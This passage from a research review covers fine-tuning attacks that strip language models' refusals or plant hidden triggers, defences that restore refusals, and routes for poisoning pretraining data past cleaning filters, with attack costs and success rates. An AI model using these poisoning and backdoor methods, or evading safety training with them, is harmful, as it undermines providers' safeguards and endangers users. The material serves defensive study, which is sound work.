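If a model refuses when its activations point far enough along $R$, a small change to how it produces or uses this one signal could affect its refusals on every subject. According to Ham and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can exploit such a direction. Goel and colleagues found that a linear classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the activations before the model begins its answer. In every model family they tested, the classifier ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 90% of the time.

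But *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that a model may still represent a request as harmful while giving a harmful answer. Fine-tuning may leave this recognition in place and break its connection to refusal. A classifier's success shows that the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, but it can't establish that a single direction controls refusals.

Other results don't fit very well with the idea that a single signal controls refusal. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning easily undoes some of the behaviour learned in safety training, while the rest persists. Qi and colleagues similarly found that refusals were more fragile on some subjects than on others. A single signal could still produce this pattern if some requests start closer to the threshold for refusal.

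Wang and colleagues also compared the weight changes that different datasets caused after one pass. The changes from two openly harmful datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The changes from one of these datasets were about as similar to those from ordinary instructions, at 0.29. Removing refusals evidently doesn't require one particular change to the weights. This is weak evidence against a single refusal direction in the activations, since many different weight changes could have the same effect on that direction.

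#### Harmful abilities remain after safety training

The third explanation is that safety training teaches a model to withhold harmful answers but doesn't remove its ability to produce them. The evidence for this is strong. Llama-2 answered harmful requests in many categories after training on ten examples, far too few to teach it about them all. Neither the ten identity-shifting examples nor the rewritten instructions contained harmful information, so the models must have learned about the forbidden subjects in earlier training.

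Harmful examples seem to do more than remove refusals. After 1,000 training steps on rewritten harmless instructions, Llama-3.2-3B refused only 6% of harmful requests, but its answers scored 2.47 out of 5 on average. The same model averaged 4.74 after 300 steps on openly harmful data. Many of its answers in the first case must have been evasive, vague or useless, even though they contained no refusal. A low refusal rate can therefore overstate how dangerous a model has become. Harmful examples may teach a model how to give detailed harmful answers, or they may remove a remaining reluctance that a search for refusal phrases misses.

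### Count or share in mixed data

A customer's dataset may contain some harmful examples among many harmless ones. If only examples that contradict the harmful behaviour can weaken it, harmless maths problems or summaries should offer little protection, and the number of harmful examples should matter more than their share of the data.

Ham and colleagues varied both the number and the share, though not in a single experiment. They gave the base version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. They scored the share of 1,000 test answers that were harmful. In order of the number of harmful examples, the results are:

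| Harmful examples | All examples | Share harmful | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 16.2% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 38.7% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 55.7% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 63.2% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 57.3% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 71.3% |

With the share of harmful examples fixed at 10%, harmful answers rose from 16.2% to 63.2% as the dataset grew, so the share alone doesn't determine the outcome. The rise could come from more harmful examples or from more training steps. A model that makes $E$ passes over $D$ examples, $N$ of them harmful, in batches of $B$ takes $ED/B$ gradient steps and processes harmful examples $EN$ times. When $N$ is always a tenth of $D$, both numbers grow with the dataset.

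The run with 250 harmful examples produced more harmful answers than the run with 300, even though harmful examples made up only a third as large a share of its data. If both runs made the same number of passes over their data, the run with 250 also took 2.5 times as many steps. So the number of harmful examples isn't the full explanation either, and the additional steps or maths problems seem to have helped the attack. This fits the Pythia experiments, where poisoned examples had more effect when fewer of them shared a batch. However, the gap is only six percentage points, and the setting that scored 16.2% here averaged 19.5% in other runs by Ham and colleagues, so differences of a few points mean little.

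#### Separating the two measures

Wang and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share of the data, using their rewritten harmless instructions instead of harmful examples. In one set of runs, they kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and varied how many were rewritten. In another, they always used 1,000 rewritten instructions and added up to 2,000 ordinary examples. The table compares runs with similar shares of rewritten instructions. It lists the percentage of harmful requests the model didn't refuse, then the average harmfulness score out of 5.

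| Share of rewritten instructions | 1,000 examples in total | 1,000 rewritten plus dialogue summaries | 1,000 rewritten plus maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | 30%, 1.48 | 79%, 1.76 | 86%, 2.04 |
| 50% | 15%, 1.40 | 86%, 1.86 | 81%, 1.78 |
| About 30% | 15%, 1.42 | 96%, 1.90 | 56%, 1.53 |

At every share, the runs with more rewritten instructions did more damage. This is good evidence that the count matters and that ordinary data dilutes the effect only weakly. The difference in harmfulness scores is smaller, and it nearly disappears in the maths runs with a share of about 30%. The results are also uneven. For example, the maths run with 1,500 added examples had a non-refusal rate of 95%, compared with 81% for the run with 1,000 and 56% for the run with 2,000. The smaller datasets may also have contained a different kind of ordinary data.

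If these runs all lasted 1,000 steps of four examples each, the model with 300 rewritten instructions out of 1,000 trained on a rewritten instruction about 1,200 times, and the model with 1,000 out of 3,000 did so about 1,330 times. The second model lost far more of its refusals despite this similar total exposure. The number of different examples may therefore matter more than how often a model sees them. In Qi and colleagues' identity-shifting experiment, however, repetition alone had a large effect.

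Goel and colleagues mixed openly harmful examples into Alpaca at a wider range of shares, from 1% to 9%, but their results don't settle whether the share matters. At 1%, the five models already gave harmful answers to between 70% and 93% of requests, and higher shares produced no consistent increase. The attack had evidently reached its full effect by 1%. Some of the damage probably came from Alpaca itself, but the comparison has no run at 0% to show how much.

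#### What the other data contains

The kind of harmless data in a fine-tuning set can matter as much as the amount of harmful data. Ham and colleagues kept 100 harmful examples in a set of 1,000 and changed only the other 900. The share of harmful answers was about 20% with maths problems, 24% with general instructions, 27% with news classification and 42% with film reviews that the model had to label as positive or negative. A threshold that works for one customer's data may be wrong for another's, even when both sets contain the same number and share of harmful examples.

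More safety training beforehand makes a small number of harmful examples less effective at removing refusals, but gives little protection against a large number. When 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, Ham and colleagues lowered the share of harmful answers from 48.1% to 22.8% and then 16.2% by increasing the safety training data from 1,000 to 5,000 and then 10,000 examples. With 500 harmful examples, the same increase lowered the share only from 79.8% to 71.3%.

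Refusals in the fine-tuning data have a much stronger effect, as expected, since they directly contradict the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on their 100 harmful examples again, with refusals mixed in. The middle column gives the prediction of the earlier formula $N/(N+M)$, where $M$ is the number of refusals.

| Refusals added to 100 harmful examples | Predicted harmful answers | Measured harmfulness rate |
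|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 23.0% |

The refusals worked better than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the model already had a strong tendency to refuse, and five passes over the new data were too few for it to match the proportions there. The measure is also strict, counting only answers with the highest harmfulness rating. Most of the benefit came from the first 50 refusals, and even with 100, the harmfulness rate stayed far above the model's original 1.8%. When Qi and colleagues added a trigger to the 100 harmful requests, the same number of refusals offered little protection, and the harmfulness rate with the trigger was 63.3%.

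## Protecting and restoring refusals during fine-tuning

Mixing refusals into harmful data preserved only part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. A single refusal can do better if the model trains on it after the harmful examples instead of alongside them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 100 harmful examples each, then restored their refusals with one safety example. They used ten for GPT-4.1 only because OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples.

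### Repair with one example

The safety example was a general question about getting past security checks, followed by a short refusal. Each model was trained on it for ten epochs. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
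| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Mistral and Qwen still answered some harmful requests after the repair, but fewer than the original models did. The repair also worked on models that had lost some refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data, and it left their accuracy on the new task almost unchanged.

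The number of safety examples needed did not grow with the number of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, one refusal example still brought the attack success rate back down to 0.0% for Llama-3.1, 17.0% for Mistral and 10.6% for Qwen. This was a meaningful test because the extra training could have made the harmful behaviour harder to undo, even though the attack success rate had little room to rise beyond its level at 100 examples. Model size also made no obvious difference, as Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

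The choice of example matters. Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to select theirs from 256 candidates, looking for refusals that would restore safety without changing the model's other answers. On Llama-2, refusals about one subject left attack success rates of 0.6% to 16.4%, while three general refusals left rates of at most 0.3%. Adding more safety examples improved safety little further and made the models noticeably worse at the customer's task.

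The repair also worked against a hidden trigger. In models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, training afterwards on one refusal without the trigger lowered the attack success rate with the trigger from 92.7% to 0.0% in Llama-3.1, from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 92.7% to 10.6% in Qwen. This is surprising because the 100 refusals that Qi and colleagues mixed into their data did little against a trigger. Mixing refusals with triggered examples may teach a model to distinguish requests with the trigger from those without it, whereas training on a refusal alone afterwards provides no such contrast and may push the model towards refusing every harmful request.

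If that is right, the repair might also make a model refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such questions. They did test general knowledge, conversation and the customer's task, and scores barely changed.

An attacker gains little by guessing the repair example, because the repair worked about as well even when the harmful data included the same question with a malicious answer. The experiments didn't test an attacker fine-tuning the repaired model again, so there is no reason to assume it would resist a second attack any better than the original model resisted the first.

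### Why one refusal may be enough

The explanation in *Safety at One Shot* is that different refusals change the weights in much the same way. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, which can be split into separate components,

$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are directions and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the component. The share of the gradient's energy in the $k$ strongest components is

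$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

For refusals, the top 20 components held 86% to 95% of the energy in the four open models, although the matrices have thousands of possible components. Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions from a single general refusal with those from the whole set of 256 and found overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap.

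Part of this concentration comes from the examples being short and is unrelated to safety. Each token in a training example contributes one component to the gradient of a weight matrix, so the gradient from a short example can't have more components than the example has tokens. Comparing these examples with equally short harmless ones would show how much of the concentration is specific to refusals.

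In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the weights directly, moving the damaged models along only the strongest components of the safety gradient. About 20 components were enough to restore refusals to their earlier level. A small move left the model unsafe, and one more than about 20% too large made it refuse ordinary requests.

They also prove that the number of training steps needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters. To bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum $\mathcal{L}^\star$, gradient descent needs on the order of

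$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^\star}{\epsilon}$$

steps, where $r$ measures how many directions have substantial curvature, $\ell$ is the greatest curvature and $\mu$ sets how steep the loss must be away from its minimum. The proof assumes that $r$ is small. It also concerns only how fast a model learns the safety example, and doesn't explain why learning one refusal makes it refuse hundreds of other requests.

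If harmful fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognize harmful requests intact, as discussed earlier, a few well-directed training steps could plausibly restore the link between recognizing such requests and refusing them.

### Removing the conflict during training

A provider can also protect refusals while the model trains on a customer's data. The method of Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compares two gradients at every step. One comes from the customer's data and the other from a small safety set that the provider keeps. Each step works as follows:

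1. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ on a batch of the customer's examples.
2. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ on a batch of safety examples.
3. Multiply the two as vectors. A negative product $g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ means that training on the customer's batch would make the model worse on the safety examples.
4. If the product is negative, remove the conflicting part of the customer's gradient:

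$$g'_{\text{user}}=g_{\text{user}}-\frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

5. Update the weights with $g'_{\text{user}}+\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\rho$ is normally 1.

For example, let $g_{\text{safe}}=(0,1)$ and $g_{\text{user}}=(3,-2)$. Their sum is $(3,-1)$, so ordinary joint training would move the second weight in the direction that harms safety. SafeGrad first reduces the customer's gradient to $(3,0)$, so the update becomes $(3,1)$. The first weight changes as much as before, while the second now moves in the direction that improves safety.

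For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change in the safety loss under ordinary joint training is about

$$-\eta\left(g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}+\rho\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\right),$$

which becomes positive if the conflict is strong enough. After the projection, it is $-\eta\rho\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$, which can't be positive however harmful the customer's data is. This guarantee covers only the safety examples in the current batch. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and can bring back some of the conflict.

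The method was tested on Google's Gemma-3-4B with a combined 1,000 film reviews and harmful examples, plus 100 safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 answers to harmful prompts that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Harmful examples among 1,000 | No defence | Safety examples mixed into the data | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
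| 150 | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

Simple mixing failed gradually as harmful examples came to outnumber the 100 safety examples, as one would expect if the two kinds of examples compete directly. SafeGrad's score stayed nearly level, though it lowered accuracy on the reviews by about half a percentage point. Because the dataset's size was fixed, the number and share of harmful examples rose together.

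The gradients conflicted only modestly. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 with harmless data and −0.16 with entirely harmful data (−1 would mean exactly opposite). This is in tension with the claim in *Safety at One Shot* that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, although a few strong components could be opposed even if the full gradients are not.

#### Ten examples or a hundred

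SafeGrad worked nearly as well with 10 safety examples as with 200. With 100 harmful examples in the data, its harmful score was 4.60 with 10 safety examples, 3.50 with 20 and 3.90 with 200. These scores differ by at most about ten answers in a thousand.

This depends on how the method measures the safety loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which trains a model to give a high probability to each token of a written refusal. Yi and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, $P_\theta$, have moved from those of the original model, $P_{\theta_0}$, on a prompt $x$:

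$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

With ten safety examples, cross-entropy gave a harmful score of 31.50, compared with 4.60 for KL. Cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to approach KL's score. Cross-entropy gives the model one correct token at each position, while KL gives it a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each example carries much more information about the original model's behavior. A model can also memorize ten refusals quickly, after which their cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, leaving little signal for the projection to use.

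The one-example repair still succeeded with ordinary cross-entropy, perhaps because its refusal came last, with no harmful examples mixed in. KL also uses more computing resources because it requires the original model's output for comparison. In one test, SafeGrad with KL used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as undefended fine-tuning, while SafeGrad with cross-entropy used about twice as much.

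### Adjusting the constraint and rehearsing refusals

Goel and colleagues also use KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but apply it to the customer's own examples and vary its strength. An estimate $s$ of how risky a batch is, between 0 and 1, sets the weight $\beta$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s.$$

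The model learns almost freely from batches estimated to be harmless but changes little on risky ones. The risk estimate comes from either a small classifier that reads the model's activations before it answers or a second language model that judges the answers.

In the attack with 300 harmful examples described earlier, this defence cut harmful answers from about 97% to between 2% and 9%. Against data with a trigger, it lowered the attack success rate in four models from more than 90% to between 4% and 18%. It helped less against identity-shifting data, where harmful answers in the two Qwen models fell from 23% to 16% and from 21% to 16%. The requests in that data are harmless, so the risk estimate may have been too low to tighten the constraint.

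SafeHold, the defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, adds two terms to the loss at every update instead of trying to recognize harmful data. The provider prepares eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal for these terms. The first term keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer close to their original values, and the second trains the model on the complete refusal.

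The second term addresses answers that open with a refusal but then turn harmful. In one fine-tuned model, the probability of a refusal at the start of the answer was at least 90% for 32 test requests, but the model still produced harmful content for 22 of them. Across five models and three tests of malicious code requests, undefended fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples gave an average attack success rate of 95%. Protecting the first token's probabilities alone lowered the rate to 72%, training on the refusal alone lowered it to 43%, and doing both lowered it to 23%.

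The original models had complied with 52% of the same requests, so these results probably reflect added safety training as well as preserved refusals. Protection also varied by model, with averages ranging from 10% for one Llama model to 39% for Mistral. Doubling or halving the weight on the refusal term made every model's average worse. The ablation runs all used the same random seed, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

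| Defence | When it acts | Different safety examples | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | After fine-tuning | 1, or 10 for GPT-4.1 | 95–99% | 0–16% |
| Yi and colleagues | During fine-tuning | 20 | 51% | 3.5% |
| Goel and colleagues | During fine-tuning | None in the loss, but the risk estimate needs its own data or model | about 97% | 2–9% |
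| *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* | During fine-tuning | 8 | 95% | 23% |

None of the four papers tests its method against the others, and their models, attacks and scoring differ too much to rank the methods. The example counts also don't show how often each example was repeated. The one-example repair took ten passes over its example, while SafeHold used all eight prompts in each of 600 updates. Its models therefore trained on safety prompts 4,800 times in total and on harmful examples 600 times. A provider can write very few safety examples and still outweigh an attacker, because the provider decides how often to repeat them in training.

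### Screening what customers upload

A provider could instead try to remove harmful examples before training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's interface, which suggests that openly harmful data can still get through a commercial service. They don't discuss what checks the data passed.

Because a small number of harmful pairs is enough, a filter has to be very accurate. The best filter in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* missed 26% of harmful pairs. If a provider deletes the pairs such a filter catches and trains on the rest, an attacker who needs ten harmful pairs to get through has to submit only about 38.

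Rejecting the whole upload would be stricter, but false alarms limit this approach. If the same filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, it would flag about 10 in a harmless set of 1,000, and adding ten harmful examples would raise that to about 17. In a set of 10,000, the same addition would raise the count from about 100 to about 107, a difference too small to reliably indicate harmful examples. Harmless data may do little to weaken the effect of harmful examples on a model, but it makes them much harder to detect.

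A filter for one subject isn't enough either. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, 300 harmful examples from general subjects, which a filter for malicious code would have missed, damaged a coding model's refusals more than either of two sets about cyberattacks. They raised the model's compliance with malicious code requests to between 92% and 98%.

A more basic problem is that most filters check examples one at a time. Fine-tuning combines the effects of many examples, so a pattern they share can change a model even when no single example is objectionable, as with the rewritten harmless instructions in the previous section. A better word filter can't solve this because it would still check each example separately.

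Checking the data's effect on the model may work better than inspecting the data itself. A provider could measure whether the gradient from a customer's data conflicts with a safety gradient, or test the finished model on harmful requests. Yi and colleagues used gradient conflict to steer training, not to screen uploads, so its error rate as a filter is unknown. Testing the finished model would miss a refusal backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test. Repairing every customer's model after fine-tuning removes the need for detection. On Llama-2, the repair took about a minute of processor time.

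### When the user controls training

All of these defences except screening require control over training. On a hosted service, the customer supplies data and the provider chooses the loss, the order of training and the final step. If a customer submits a repaired model for another round of harmful fine-tuning, the provider can repair it again.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on their own computer, where they can leave out the safety gradient, skip the repair, or undo it with more harmful examples. The developer can therefore protect the model only before releasing it. The one-example repair still helps honest users whose harmless fine-tuning has weakened refusals, but it can't stop someone who wants to remove them.

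Yi and colleagues describe several ways to protect refusals during fine-tuning. Some developers train the model against simulated attacks, others try to erase harmful knowledge, and newer methods make the model collapse if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. Vaccine, which takes the first approach, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite such disturbances.

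Later tests found that Vaccine gave little lasting protection:

| Test | Amount of fine-tuning | Harmful answers without Vaccine | With Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, five models | 300 harmful examples, 20 passes | 96–97% | 86–89% |
| *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, five models | 300 harmful examples, 600 updates | 95% | 94% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2 | A harmless database task | 15.4% | 14.6% |

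These figures show that the protection had mostly gone by the end of training, but not when it failed, which could have been after 20 steps or 500. The testers were also promoting rival defences, so they had less reason than Vaccine's inventors to find its best settings.

Even an exact breaking point holds only for the learning rate, batch size and dataset tested. If a safeguard survives 500 steps with one combination, someone with the weights can try others until one works. The first attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 US cents, so if a safeguard made a similar attack a hundred times as expensive, it would still cost less than 20 dollars.

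## Keeping a few hundred documents out of a training corpus

An attacker who poisons pretraining data doesn't control the training run, so the poisoned documents have to get through the developer's data collection and cleaning before a model trains on them. If a few hundred documents are enough for a simple backdoor, the developer has to keep out nearly everything the attacker plants. How hard that is depends first on how many documents an outsider can get in.

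### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways to place chosen content in well-known datasets. One relies on expired domain names. Many image datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of links with captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the linked domains have since expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it.

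For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with about 400 and 750 million images. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. To test such an attack, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time, and a variant of the attack made it label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought a few expired domains, logged requests to them, and counted over 800 downloads of these datasets that they could have poisoned.

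Text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl, a public archive, supplies most of the web text in open pretraining datasets. It stores copies of pages, so the new owner of a domain can change only what future crawls collect.

The other attack is on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles on a fixed schedule. Developers train on these copies instead of the live site. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before the removal keeps the bad text permanently. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. They found that about 32% of reverted edits in 18 months of edit records had stayed up for more than an hour. They made no edits themselves.

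The estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English copy is deliberately low. It includes only edits made before the earliest time the article could have been copied, and it allows for the chance that someone reverts them before the latest possible time. The figure was higher for most of the other languages studied, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

Treating the 6.5% as a success rate per edit makes it easier to compare with the pretraining experiments. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in the English copy would need about 3,800 edits. Rate limits and blocked accounts would make that difficult, but the attacker could try the same article more than once, and the estimate doesn't account for this.

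#### What changed afterwards

Maintainers can prevent the domain attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three similar datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

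Checking hashes gives complete protection against swapped images, an attack that nobody is known to have carried out, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available data.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors would catch 90% of vandalism with a one-day delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay, so an attacker would need five times as many edits to get the same number through. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came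 out.

### Comments on other people's websites

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how much text an outsider could place through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything on live sites, and then ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, a public pretraining corpus. Each share in the table is relative to what remained after the previous step.

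| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

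This overstates the attack's difficulty because an attacker has no reason to try pages that lack a comment section. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is about 4%, so getting 250 comments into the corpus would take only about 6,300 successful posts. But it also understates the difficulty because posting may fail. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only 23% let people post without an account, and the study could not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would remove.

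The comparison with 250 documents is also inexact. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching the total amount of poisoned text would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore more than 200,000 successful posts. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments, each surrounded by a page of clean text, would implant a backdoor.

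Advertising did not give attackers a way to add text to a training corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the slots fill only when a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text a crawler doesn't collect with the page.

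### What real attempts have put into the crawl

Some website owners already try to feed bad text to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools for doing this into public training data. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, mainly to waste the crawlers' time.

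The researchers used Reddit posts to identify eight public addresses that reportedly served such output. They then checked what Common Crawl had stored from each between January and June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. Two other sites, run by Iocaine's developer, added 4,353 more.

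Far fewer documents seem to reach a finished corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched for maze pages in two of the Common Crawl crawls included in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those crawls, but the researchers found only one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents.

So a hobby project can get hundreds of documents into the main public archive, but this doesn't demonstrate a backdoor, because the tools don't pair a fixed trigger with a fixed response and the study trained no models on their output. The researchers found errors in 68% of the Poison Fountain documents they checked by hand, but these errors compete with correct documentation elsewhere on the web, so fourteen such documents would probably have no measurable effect. Someone using the same route to plant a rare trigger would be more worrying. Carlini and colleagues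 looked for signs that anyone had bought expired domains to poison two of the image datasets and found none.

### How accurate a filter has to be

Suppose an attacker plants $M$ documents, the developer collects a share $q$ of them, and a filter catches a share $r$ of those. The number left in the corpus is

$$N = Mq(1-r).$$

The gibberish backdoor failed in every pretraining run with 100 poisoned documents, so a developer might aim to keep $N$ below 100. The table shows the share of poisoned documents a filter would have to catch to meet that target.

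| Planted documents | If the developer collects all of them | If the developer collects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 90% | more than 0% |
| 10,000 | more than 99% | more than 90% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99% |

Suppose an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents to work, however much clean data the corpus contains. If the attacker submits ten times as many poisoned documents, the filter's miss rate must fall to a tenth of what it was to give the same protection.

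A larger corpus makes the filter's mistakes harder to deal with. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it flags about a million in a corpus of a billion. If the corpus also contains 10,000 planted documents and the filter catches 99% of them, only about 1% of the flagged documents are poisoned. Checking a million documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

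A developer can delete the documents a filter flags without checking them. Deleting a million documents out of a billion removes 0.1% of the data, which would hardly affect the model. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data has to be more careful, because a false alarm there affects a customer. In pretraining, a developer could accept a filter that wrongly deletes 5% or 10% of clean text if it caught nearly all the poison. The harm would depend on which documents it deleted, since a filter that often flagged technical manuals or text in a small language could remove most of the corpus's text of that kind.

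A filter's catch rate also depends on the attacker. Developers measure it on known poison, but an attacker can test documents against public filters and plant only those that pass. A filter that catches 99% of ordinary poison might catch almost none of these documents.

Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived filtering, but survival did not significantly improve. This is probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, and the comment is a small part of it. An attacker who owns the website controls the whole page and may do better.

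### What ordinary cleaning removes

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, but mainly to improve quality. Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through the public cleaning steps of three pretraining datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The table shows the share of documents that passed.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
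| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already accepted into FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The DCLM-baseline steps caught 99.9% of Poison Fountain text, which would leave about 10 of 10,000 planted documents. They did this by rejecting nearly everything, including 98.8% of the text that FineWeb had already accepted. FineWeb's steps removed a larger share of real documentation than of the poison that imitates it. Most of the Poison Fountain text that these pipelines removed failed a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter and does not check whether the content is true.

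In the comment experiment, the filters also hardly distinguished between planted and natural comments. They removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments that had survived text extraction and 92.8% of the pages with their natural comments.

Cleaning gave almost no protection for code. The cleaning steps of StarCoder2, a family of code models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw GitHub code. Among the code documents checked by hand, 66.5% had a defect before cleaning and 65.2% afterwards. This test assumed that somebody had uploaded the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data comes from.

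#### Deduplication

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so it stops an attacker from reaching a threshold by publishing one page many times. It works well against low-effort attempts. Common Crawl captured the blogger's trap 179 times, but only 55 of the pages were distinct. Deduplication is less effective against the Nepenthes maze and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each address or request. Only 16 of their 525 captures were repeats. In the comment experiment, deduplication removed nothing that the other steps had left.

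Writing distinct documents is no longer much of an obstacle for attackers. Hu and colleagues used a commercial language model to vary the topic and style of their poisoned documents, with enough combinations for 500,000 different ones.

#### Perplexity and quality scores

A perplexity filter should remove the random characters in a gibberish backdoor, but not fluent poison. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so the filter would be more likely to remove real web text than the poison.

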